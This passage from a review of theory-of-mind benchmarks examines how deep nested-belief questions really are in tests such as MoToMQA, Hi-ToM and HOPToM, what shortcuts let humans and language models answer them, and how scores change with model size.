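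### How deep adults can go

MoToMQA takes its format from a test that Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall published in 1998, and Dunbar also helped create MoToMQA. In studies with the older test, accuracy dropped sharply after four nested mental states. Adults' accuracy on MoToMQA drops at the same point, from 98% at level 5 to 82% at level 6, though this result is based on 14 statements per level.

O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues argue in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015) that faulty questions may have caused part of the earlier drop. They examined 50 mental-state questions from the older test and found that 13 did not nest their mental states in one chain. One supposedly fourth-order question was about Simon imagining that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry her. These are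 three separate thoughts, none more than second-order. Another seven questions had no answer in the story.

O'Grady and colleagues also objected that the factual questions had simpler grammar than the mental-state ones. MoToMQA's factual statements may have the same weakness, since a sentence can list five facts without nesting them.

For their own experiment, O'Grady and colleagues wrote four stories with up to seven nested mental states. Actors performed each story in one version and a narrator told it in another. Sixty-six students chose between two video clips, only one of which fit the story. They were right about 90% of the time, with no clear decline up to the seventh order.

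Acted scenes made the task easier in some ways. The students did worse on questions about mental states than on comparable questions about things like who owned what, but only when the stories were narrated. They replayed clips more often as the order rose, except for acted clips about mental states. But they did worst when they watched an acted story and then had to choose between narrated clips.

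### Right answers from part of the chain

People can often answer such questions without following the whole chain, as Wilson, Hruby and colleagues showed in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023). One statement from an earlier study nests nine mental states about Frank's shopping trip, and it is false. Wilson and colleagues made 16 shorter versions by keeping one to eight of the mental states from either the beginning or the end. Fourteen of these are also false, so a person who understood only part of the original would usually still give the right answer. More than half of the questions in the earlier study and in O'Grady and colleagues' study have similar problems. MoToMQA uses the same true/false format, so its statements could have them too.

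Wilson and colleagues wrote two new stories in which most of the shorter chains lead to a different answer. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. Mary hides it behind a bush. Mum, Dad and Gran then see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, but on the way in Gran suggests the study. Mary then runs into Peter, and they leave it on a shelf in the living room instead. Peter later hides it in his bedroom.

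The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. Each of the seven options matches a different part of the chain:

| What the respondent works out | Answer |
|---|---|
| what Gran thinks | the study |
| what Dad thinks Gran thinks | the kitchen |
| what Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | under the family car |
| what Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | behind a bush |
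| what Peter thinks | the bedroom |
| what Peter thinks Mary thinks | the living room |
| the whole chain | the little box |

In the first study, 66 participants answered fifth-order questions about two older stories and the two new ones. They were right 80% of the time on the older stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. A bonus for getting everything right made no significant difference. In the second study, new participants who saw only the new stories scored 15%. Another group scored 45% after the researchers offered £10 for a perfect result, encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and built up to the full question one name at a time. Because this group was offered both the money and the help, the study can't separate their effects.

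Wilson and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt that people reason this deeply. With $A$ people, $L$ locations and $R$ nested beliefs, the number of possible mental states is

$$AL\,(AL - L)^{R-1}.$$

The innermost belief can belong to any of $A$ people and be about any of $L$ places, and each further layer multiplies the number of possibilities by $AL - L$. Two people and two places give four possibilities at the first order and 64 at the fifth. Peter's story, with five people and seven places, gives about 21.5 million at the fifth.

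Answering one question takes far less work than this, because it names only one chain. The shortcut for Hi-ToM stories without claims even works here. Peter was the first of the five to lose sight of the drawing, when it was in the little box.

The drop from 80% to 17% may have other causes besides the blocked shortcuts. The new stories have five characters instead of four, and the drawing keeps moving. Participants made errors even on the second-order questions, although many five- and six-year-olds pass simpler second-order tests. The answer key is also open to dispute. When Mary turns up with his drawing, Peter could well guess that the adults in the garden saw her take it. He would then have no reason to think Mary believes that they think it is still in the box. The 17% may therefore underestimate adults' ability, and the 80% probably overestimates it. In a small pilot by You and colleagues,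 people also did badly on fourth- and fifth-order questions designed to require every step.

### Why MoToMQA and Hi-ToM disagree

At the fourth order, which is MoToMQA's level 5, GPT-4 scored just above 20% on Hi-ToM and 82% on MoToMQA.

Much of this gap comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing correctly. Its score is then

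$$k + (1 - k)\,c.$$

Guessing alone would score about 7% on Hi-ToM, so a score of 20% means that the model answered about 14% of the questions without guessing. A model that did the same on MoToMQA, where guessing alone would score 50%, would score 57%. The different chance levels therefore account for about 37 of the 62 points between the two scores, leaving 25 to explain.

Some of the remaining difference may come from what a reader has to keep track of in the stories. Hi-ToM's stories contain many more changes that matter than MoToMQA's, though they may not be much longer, because most of their lines are short. The model also has to apply Hi-ToM's artificial rules about trust. MoToMQA's stories are about relationships, which language models have read a great deal about. GPT-4 itself may also have changed between the Hi-ToM tests in mid-2023 and the MoToMQA tests in January 2024.

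Another likely reason is that stories like MoToMQA's sometimes give a character's mental state outright. In one of the older stories that Wilson and colleagues reused, four people are waiting for a job interview, and the reader is told that Sophie, Peter and Fiona all think Gavin is rather rude. The fifth-order question is what Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks. The answer is that Gavin should be less condescending, and every shorter part of the chain has the same answer. In MoToMQA's own stories, readers have to infer at least some mental states from cues such as a raised eyebrow. But if several characters share an attitude, a respondent can judge a long statement about it correctly without working out who knows what about whom.

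In Hi-ToM, too, respondents can often answer correctly by working out only part of the chain, but it has to be the right part. One example is the fourth-order question about what Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks, in the pear story without the claims. Respondents who work out only what Emma thinks will get it right, but those who work out only what Isabella thinks, or what she thinks Aiden thinks, will get it wrong.

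## How much depth the questions really require

Wilson et al. showed that people can often answer a long question about nested beliefs from only part of its chain. You et al. measure this problem by counting the events in a story that the layers of a question depend on. In their opening example, four people watch someone move a cake for the last time, and each knows that the others are watching. The question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. It has four layers of belief, but all four depend on the same event, so a respondent who remembers where the cake went will get it right.

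### Counting supporting events

A prefix is the first part of a chain of nested beliefs, read from the outermost person inwards. "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" has three prefixes: Isabella alone, Isabella and Aiden, and the whole chain. The supporting event of a prefix is the latest event in the story that settles what the prefix believes. If $s_j$ is the supporting event for the first $j$ names in a question of order $k$, the effective order is the number of different supporting events:

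$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k.$$

A question has full effective order if $r = k$, which means that every name leads to a different event.

When a question asks what one person believes, the supporting event is the latest one that changed that person's belief. When it asks about a longer chain, such as what one person thinks another thinks, the first person must have witnessed the event or heard about it, and must have reason to think that the next person did too, and so on down the chain. An event can therefore support a chain in one order but not in reverse. In OpenToM's story about the rubber duck, Sam secretly watches Amy move the duck to her backpack. The move determines what Sam thinks Amy thinks about the duck's location, but not what Amy thinks Sam thinks, because she doesn't know he saw it.

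The pear story without the claims shows how much the order of the names can matter. All five characters saw Emma's move, but only Aiden and Isabella saw Aiden's, and only Isabella saw her own.

| Prefix | Supporting event | Where the pear is, according to the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella | Isabella's move | red treasure chest |
| Isabella, Aiden | Aiden's move | blue crate |
| Isabella, Aiden, Emma | Emma's move | blue suitcase |
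| Emma | Emma's move | blue suitcase |
| Emma, Aiden | Emma's move | blue suitcase |
| Emma, Aiden, Isabella | Emma's move | blue suitcase |

Both full questions are third-order and have the same answer. The one that starts with Isabella has an effective order of three, so a respondent who stops after one or two names gets it wrong. The one that starts with Emma has an effective order of one, so a respondent can stop after her name and still get it right.

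### Why Hi-ToM's stories rarely reach full depth

Hi-ToM's script picks the names in a question at random, which limits how often a question has full effective order. The size of this limit follows from the earliest-leaver rule. The calculation here is independent of both papers.

In a one-chapter story without claims, the supporting event of a prefix is the last move before the first of its members left. For full effective order, the names must therefore run in exactly the reverse of the order in which people left. A set of $k$ different names can stand in $k!$ orders, and only one of them works, so

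$$P(r = k) \le \frac{1}{k!}.$$

This gives probabilities of 50% at the second order, 16.7% at the third and 4.2% at the fourth. These are upper limits, because someone must also move the object between each of these departures and the next. If each character independently has a 50% chance of moving the object, the probabilities fall to 34.7%, 6.1% and 0.7%.

The table compares these numbers with what You and colleagues found when they worked out the effective order of every question in Hi-ToM.

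| Order | Upper limit | With coin-toss moves | Audit, without claims | Audit, with claims | Audit, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.7% | 29.3% | 57.8% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 6.1% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

The audit covers 75 questions per order, all without claims. The coin-toss estimate predicts that about 26, 5 and 1 of them have full effective order, and the audit found 22, 2 and 0. The agreement is only rough evidence, since the audited stories have up to three chapters, but it suggests that the shortage comes from the script's design, so writing more stories the same way would not fix it.

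Longer chains don't add much depth either. Each additional name is less likely to bring in a new event, and the average effective order is at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1k$ for $k$ names. This limit is 2.08 for four names, and the audit's average for stories without claims is 1.84. A question would need to name 31 different people before the limit reached four.

Claims raise the effective order because they give people who left early newer information. Without Aiden's claim, Emma's move determines both what Emma thinks and what Emma thinks Isabella thinks, so the second-order question has an effective order of one. On a strict reading of Hi-ToM's rules, adding the claim changes the effective order to two, because the claim determines Emma's own belief while the older move still determines what she thinks Isabella thinks. The names no longer have to be in reverse order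 of departure, so the limit of $1/k!$ doesn't apply to stories with claims.

All three fourth-order questions with full effective order come from stories with claims. You et al. count 45 such stories out of 120, although He et al. say that half of the stories, or 60, contain claims. Perhaps the other 15 have claims only about objects that the questions aren't about.

### The audit of four benchmarks

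You and colleagues also audited the hardest questions in ToMi and ExploreToM. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, the benchmark presented in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, to find stories that a particular model fails on. Its program assembles a story from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or having a private chat. It repeatedly tests the model on partial stories and prioritizes continuing the ones where the model makes the most mistakes.

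| Benchmark | Questions audited | Order | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a fourth-order question needs four different events to reach full effective order and a second-order question needs only two. Hi-ToM has the highest average of the three, but 89 of its 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of one or two.

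You and colleagues identify three reasons why a layer adds no new event. The percentages are shares of the collapsed layers in Hi-ToM:

- In subsumed perspectives (54%), the added person shares the event that already supports the shorter prefix. When Aiden last saw the pear, Isabella was in the room with him, so adding her name after his changes nothing.
- In idle gaps (33%), people saw different parts of the story, but nothing relevant happened in between. Charlotte left after Emma, but nobody moved the pear between the two departures. Emma's move therefore supports both what Charlotte thinks and what Charlotte thinks Emma thinks.
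- In reported mental states (13%), one claim or explicit statement settles several layers. After Aiden's public claim, Charlotte believes it and also expects Emma to believe it.

In ExploreToM, idle gaps account for 2,881 of the 3,080 questions that fall short, probably because its stories contain many events, such as salting an apple, that don't change where an object is. The audit leaves out nearly two thirds of ExploreToM's second-order questions, including those about whether one person thinks another knows something, so the 6.6% applies only to questions about locations.

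Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer would change when the question names a different person. "Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" passes this test, since replacing Aiden with Emma in the question changes the answer from the crate to the suitcase. Its effective order is still one, because Aiden's move determines both layers. The test is weaker than requiring a separate event for each person named.

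The audit's accuracy depends on the program that turns each story into a record of who saw what. To test the program, You and colleagues used its records to answer the questions and compared the results with the published answers. The answers matched on 98.5% of the ExploreToM questions. In ToMi, they matched on all 550 questions that the dataset marks as needing theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. To explain the mismatches, You and colleagues point to errors in ToMi's answer key that other researchers reported in 2021. If some of the mismatches come from errors in their own records instead, the 36.2% could be off by several percentage points. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its results.

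MoToMQA was harder to audit because its stories are handwritten, with no script recording who saw what, and its statements involve wishes and feelings as well as beliefs. You et al. used a language model to find the supporting events. They also recounted the layers, because Street et al. count every mental-state verb, even when two verbs are side by side rather than nested.

| MoToMQA level | Order if every verb were nested | Order by You and colleagues' count | Mean effective order |
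|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 2.00 |

No statement has an effective order above three, even at levels 4 to 6. For 10 of the 21 true statements at those levels, the story states the nested mental state outright. GPT-4 therefore scored 93% at level 6 on statements that depend on about two events each and have at most four nested mental states instead of five. The averages are approximate because each level has 14 statements and the annotator was a language model, but they make it less surprising that GPT-4 did no worse at level 6 than at level 4.

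### What a respondent with limited depth would score on Hi-ToM

It is easier to answer a question correctly without following the whole chain when its effective order is low or its answer matches that of a simpler question. In Hi-ToM, the correct answer is the same as the answer to a shorter prefix of the chain or the object's real final location in 66.7% of second-order questions, 79.2% of third-order questions and 85% of fourth-order questions.

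A model could not score 85% with one simple trick, because it would have to know which of the simpler answers to give. Repeating the answer to the story's first-order question, for example, would work poorly. He and colleagues report that only 22.2% of the correct fourth-order answers match that answer. Hi-ToM's first-order question is about the innermost person, while the shortest prefix is about the outermost.

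The earliest-leaver rule gives a better idea of what limited depth can achieve. Suppose a respondent follows only $m$ of the names in a question, makes no mistakes about them and ignores the rest. In a one-chapter story without claims, the answer is right whenever the first person to leave is among those $m$ names. With $k$ names in random order, this happens with probability $m/k$. The respondent will sometimes be right in the other cases too, so these are minimum scores:

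| Names followed | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

At least on the simplest stories, a respondent who never followed more than two names could match the roughly 80% that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored on Hi-ToM. The comparison is loose, because the models also had to handle claims and longer stories. Even so, an overall score of 80% is no evidence of reasoning beyond the second order. The table also shows that on the simplest stories, a respondent who tracked just one person perfectly would have scored at least 25% at the fourth order. GPT-4 scored just above 20% at that order, so it probably made mistakes about individual people as well as failing to nest their beliefs.

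Hi-ToM's higher-order questions are even harder to interpret because the two released copies of a question, one for each kind of prompting, sometimes have different correct answers. None of the 138 conflicts is at order zero or one. There are 35 at order two, 48 at order three and 55 at order four, where they affect 46% of the questions.

A respondent who gives the same answer to both copies of such a question can be marked right on at most one. Over both copies, such a respondent can score at most 88.5% overall and 77% at the fourth order. If He and colleagues used the same files for their 2023 tests, they also graded the two kinds of prompting against different answer keys, which is another reason not to read much into GPT-4's small gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The conflicts don't affect the audit of effective order, which relies on the stories, not the published answers.

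### Short solutions to deep questions

A respondent can sometimes answer a question of full effective order without reasoning through every layer. For example, the question about Isabella, Aiden and Emma has an effective order of three, but a respondent can use the earliest-leaver rule to answer it by finding who left first.

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a prompting method. The model numbers the sentences of a story and lists which ones each character witnessed. A separate tool then finds the sentences that everyone named in the question witnessed. The nested question becomes a first-order one about what the innermost person believed during that shared time. In the pear example, the shared time ends when Emma leaves, and she believes then that the pear is in the suitcase. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions rose from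 65.5% to 94.5%, and it did not fall when Hou and colleagues added third-order questions.

The method depends on people knowing what the others saw. Sam and Amy both see the duck go into the backpack, so relying on the events they both saw would suggest that Amy thinks Sam thinks it is there. But Amy doesn't know Sam saw the move, so she thinks he believes the duck is still in the bucket. The method therefore fails when someone watches secretly, but a high effective order alone doesn't make it fail.

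A claim can also raise a question's effective order. With Aiden's claim, the question "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" has an effective order of three. Isabella's move determines the first layer, Aiden's move the second, and the claim the last two. Yet a respondent can answer the question from Emma's own belief alone. You and colleagues acknowledge that effective order does not establish the minimum reasoning a respondent needs.

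A question with a low effective order can still be hard. First-order questions always have an effective order of one, yet on some groups of ExploreToM stories GPT-4o answered only 9% of them correctly and Llama-3.1 70B answered none correctly. The scores are low partly because Sclar and colleagues selected those stories for the models' failures on them, but they still show that the models can lose track of a single person's belief.

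Irrelevant detail is another source of difficulty, which effective order doesn't measure. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) counts how many changes a respondent has to track to answer a question, and how many can be ignored. In samples of 50 problems, ToMi and FANToM required tracking about the same number of changes, 2.6 and 2.4, but FANToM had about 59 irrelevant changes, compared with about four in ToMi. Models made more errors on benchmarks that scored higher on a measure combining both counts, which gave the irrelevant changes a small weight. The comparison covered only five benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways.

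### How HOPToM guarantees separate events

To get questions with full effective order, You et al. reversed the usual procedure and wrote the story last. They first decided who would see or hear each event and which questions to ask, then checked that every prefix had its own supporting event.

They designed ten prototypes, using situations such as secret observation, late arrival, lies, honest mistakes and finding out later what someone else knew. Each prototype has ten variants with different names, settings, objects and wording. Each variant appears as a narrative and as a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts. Every text has nine questions:

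- Five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, have full effective order.
- Four controls, one at each order from two to five, name just as many people but allow a simpler solution. In most of them, some layers share a supporting event. In one control out of eight, every layer has its own event, but a simpler question happens to have the same answer.

The controls are not trivial, since their average effective order rises from 1.2 for second-order questions to 3.1 for fifth-order questions. Comparing them with the certified questions helps separate the effect of long wording from that of keeping several perspectives apart.

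### Accuracy on certified questions

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 1,000 certified questions. The models received no answer options and did not use extended reasoning. Using extended reasoning raises the scores considerably. The last row applies the simple model of compounding errors, with the first-order average of 73.5% as the chance of success at each step.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
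|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Steady compounding | 73.5 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 21.5 |

Accuracy falls steeply with depth, roughly as compounding errors would predict, but not smoothly. Two models did better at the third order than at the second, and two did better at the fifth than at the fourth. These rises could be sampling error, because the 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots. If the 20 versions of each plot were independent, a score of 20% would have a standard error of about three points. If a model always got all 20 versions of a plot right or all 20 wrong, the standard error would be about 13 points. Even that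 would not explain the fall from the first order to the fourth, but it could explain the smaller ups and downs.

You and colleagues suggest another reason for the rise at the fifth order. In all certified questions, the supporting events run backwards in time, with the outermost person's belief depending on the latest event and the full chain on the earliest. The answer to a fifth-order question therefore tends to be one of the first places in the story, so a model can often answer correctly by naming an early location. They varied the positions of the events and put other events between them to make this harder, but a future version could avoid the pattern.

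The controls suggest that effective order does not explain the whole decline. Averaged over the second to fifth orders, the four models scored 32.5% on certified questions and 40.3% on the controls in the narratives. They did only about eight points better when a simpler solution was available, so most of the difficulty must come from something both kinds of question share, such as long chains of names or complicated plots.

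Shortcuts made a much bigger difference to the two open models that You and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Some certified questions have the same answer as a simpler question, even though each layer has its own event. On certified questions of the second order and above, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56% when the answers matched, but both scored 10% when they didn't. Full effective order therefore doesn't rule out this shortcut, and a benchmark has to check for matching answers separately.

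The answer format also greatly affected one model's score. When You and colleagues offered seven options, including "I don't know", Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the certified narrative questions rose from 35.2% with open-ended answers to 89.2%. GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55%, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.0% to 45.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell slightly. If Claude had known 35.2% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored only 44%. Either it could rule out nearly all the wrong options, or its open-ended score greatly understates what it can work out from the stories. Either way, it is risky to treat its 16% at the fourth order as a measure of its theory of mind.

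### The human pilot

You et al. also tested 20 adults from a Chinese online survey panel. Each read three of the stories and typed answers to all 27 questions without being able to reread the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The control scores at the third and fifth orders were calculated from the published averages.

| Questions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
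| Certified | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Controls | none | 76.7 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 11.7 |

The participants did far better on the controls at the second and fourth orders, but no better at the third and fifth. With only three stories, each score is based on three questions, so one confusing question can change the pattern.

Memory probably explains many of the errors. The participants got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, although these ask about just one person's belief. The models had the story in front of them, so the pilot can't show whether people or models are better at answering such questions. The participants were fairly confident, averaging 3.8 out of 5, but even their most confident answers were right less than half the time.

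Wilson and colleagues' study is a fairer test of people's reasoning because the story stayed on the screen, and participants still did badly on fifth-order questions that blocked most shortcuts. By contrast, *Does reading words help you to read minds?* reports a replication of O'Grady and colleagues' experiment in which people could handle up to seven levels, even on a stricter measure. Many of the original questions have the flaws that Wilson and colleagues identified, so auditing the supporting events in those stories would help show which result is closer to people's real limit.

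## How accuracy changes with model size

Larger language models usually score higher on theory-of-mind benchmarks, but the gain depends heavily on the question. The effect of size is easiest to judge by comparing models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. No two of the five models tested on MoToMQA differed only in size, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

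### The Qwen2.5 series on fourth-order questions

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models before training them further. They used the 600 original Hi-ToM questions and another 600 fourth-order questions generated with He and colleagues' script. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both sets, and on ToMi and ExploreToM.

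| Model | New fourth-order questions | Hi-ToM, orders 0 to 4 | ToMi | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.2 | 40.7 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.5 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B-1M | 17.8 | 40.7 | 54.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.5 | 58.5 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
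| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 57.2 | 65.0 |

From 0.5B to 7B parameters, accuracy rises by 22 points on Hi-ToM overall but by only 5 on the fourth-order questions. With 600 questions, each fourth-order score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. Even the full 5-point gain is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

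Lu and colleagues don't break down Hi-ToM accuracy by order. If its fourth-order questions are as hard as the new ones, average accuracy over orders zero to three must have risen from about 32% to 58%. Some of that gain probably comes from order-zero questions.

Increasing model size may still help with deep questions. All four models scored close to 25%, the minimum for a respondent who follows just one person on the simplest Hi-ToM stories, so they may all have been too weak at the task for a difference in nested reasoning to show up. They were large enough to produce the right answers, since even the 0.5B model exceeds 80% on the same questions after training on lower-order ones.

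GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do far better at the fourth order, but they also differ from the Qwen models in data and training, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Differences in data and training can matter a lot. The 7B-1M model, a version of the 7B model for very long inputs, has the same number of parameters but scored 11 points lower on the fourth-order questions, which is more than twice the gap between the 0.5B and 7B models.

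A model could also reach the two high scores without four layers of reasoning, since following two people is enough to score at least 50% on the simplest stories. The rise from 29% to 59% could therefore mean that DeepSeek-V3 tracks two or three people while Qwen2.5 7B tracks one.

On ToMi and ExploreToM, accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) scored 60.5% on ExploreToM, the highest in its series, and GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o on both benchmarks. Lu and colleagues point out that "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" to only 4%. A model that tends to answer "yes" therefore gains points, which might explain the 0.5B model's score.

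### Where a bigger Qwen3 gains its points

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Hi-ToM accuracy by belief order. The table shows the percentages for models that answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | 0 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
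| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 69.4 |

The 32B model is four times as large as the 8B model and scores 2.8 points higher on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from the question about where the object really is. On the belief questions, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 49.0%, or four more correct answers out of 960.

Hi-ToM has 480 belief questions, so Gong and colleagues probably got those 960 answers by using both released copies of each question. If so, the conflicts between the two answer keys add noise to any comparison at deeper levels of belief.

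DeepSeek-V3 does no better than Qwen3-8B on first-order questions but scores 24 points higher on fourth-order ones. If it worked through a fourth-order question one person at a time and was right 65% of the time at each step, it would score about 18%, so it must often reach the answer some other way. Under the earliest-leaver rule, a model that tends to pick early locations would do well on deep questions and badly on some first-order ones. This bias would explain the pattern without any skill at nesting beliefs, but Gong and colleagues did not test for it.

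Older results are also mixed. From Llama-2 7B to 70B, OpenToM scores rose on first-order multi-hop questions but fell slightly on second-order questions about exact locations.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

The largest studies of model size use only first-order questions, but they include the true-belief controls that many benchmarks lack. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models with up to 70B parameters.

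They used 192 short passages that Sean Trott and others had published in 2023, made up of 16 versions each of 12 plots. In one plot, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study. In half of the versions, Ed watches her, so he has a true belief about where the keys are. In the other half, he doesn't see the move, so his belief is false. The final sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" (explicit) or "Ed goes to get the keys from the" (implicit). The versions also vary which room comes first and which comes last in the passage, so a model can't succeed by always picking the most recent one.

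Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked which of the two rooms a model gave the higher probability as the next word, and counted that room as its answer. Guessing would score 50%. They estimate that each additional billion parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, so 10B more parameters would take a model from 50% to about 62%. That estimate can't apply equally to true and false beliefs, because larger models did much better on false beliefs but worse on true ones.

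OLMo 2, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its training data are public. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data and found none of the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main training stage, before any training to follow instructions.

| Passage | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
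| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1 | 100 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

When the final sentence contains "thinks", the 13B model gets 94% of the false-belief passages right but only 19% of the true-belief ones. It usually predicts that Ed will look for the keys in the hall, even when he has just watched Seana carry them to the study.

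Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" itself causes the pattern. People tend to say "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" when they doubt it or know it is wrong, and "Ed knows" when it is true. A model trained on enough text could learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. To test this, they recorded how the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to the model's activity while it read passages from other plots. Adding the difference to "goes to get" passages made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the wording causes part of the pattern, at least in that model.

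Later training changed the effect of the wording but did not remove it. Across the 17 models, versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better on false beliefs with the implicit wording, while versions trained to reason did worse on them and became more dependent on the word "thinks".

### What a false-belief score hides

A model could get a perfect false-belief score by always naming the first location. The two kinds of passage together separate this habit from real tracking. Let $f$ be a model's accuracy on false beliefs and $t$ its accuracy on true beliefs. It names the first location in a share $f$ of the false-belief passages and a share $1-t$ of the true-belief ones. The difference between the shares shows how much its answer depends on what the character saw:

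$$s = f - (1 - t) = f + t - 1.$$

The average of the shares shows how often it names the first location overall:

$$b = \frac{f + (1 - t)}{2}.$$

The false-belief score is then $f = b + s/2$, so it rises if the model pays more attention to what the character saw, but also if it simply names the first location more often. Applied to the OLMo 2 results, averaged over the two wordings, this gives:

| Measure | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
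|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs correct ($f$) | 27% | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| True beliefs correct ($t$) | 76% | 84% | 54% | 55% |
| All passages correct | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| Names the first location ($b$) | 26% | 23% | 60% | 68% |
| Dependence on what the character saw ($s$) | 3 points | 15 points | 28 points | 46 points |

The false-belief score rises by 64 points as model size increases from 1B to 32B parameters. About 42 of those points come from naming the first location more often, and about 21 from taking account of what the character saw. The larger models do understand these passages better, but the false-belief score alone overstates the improvement about threefold.

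The same caution applies to SimpleToM, which has no true-belief control. From Llama-3.1 8B to 405B, awareness scores rose but judgement scores fell sharply, so the larger model may be more inclined to answer "no" as well as better at inferring what people know.

### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same 192 passages on 41 open-weight models from five families. For each passage they calculated

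$$\log \frac{P(\text{first location})}{P(\text{second location})}$$

and tested whether it was higher when the character had missed the move. It was for 14 of the models, or 34%, after a correction for running so many tests.

Sensitivity in this sense is a weaker requirement than answering correctly. Suppose a model assigns "study" four times the probability of "hall" when Ed saw the move, and twice the probability when he didn't. Its probabilities shift in the right direction, but it answers "study" both times and gets half the passages right.

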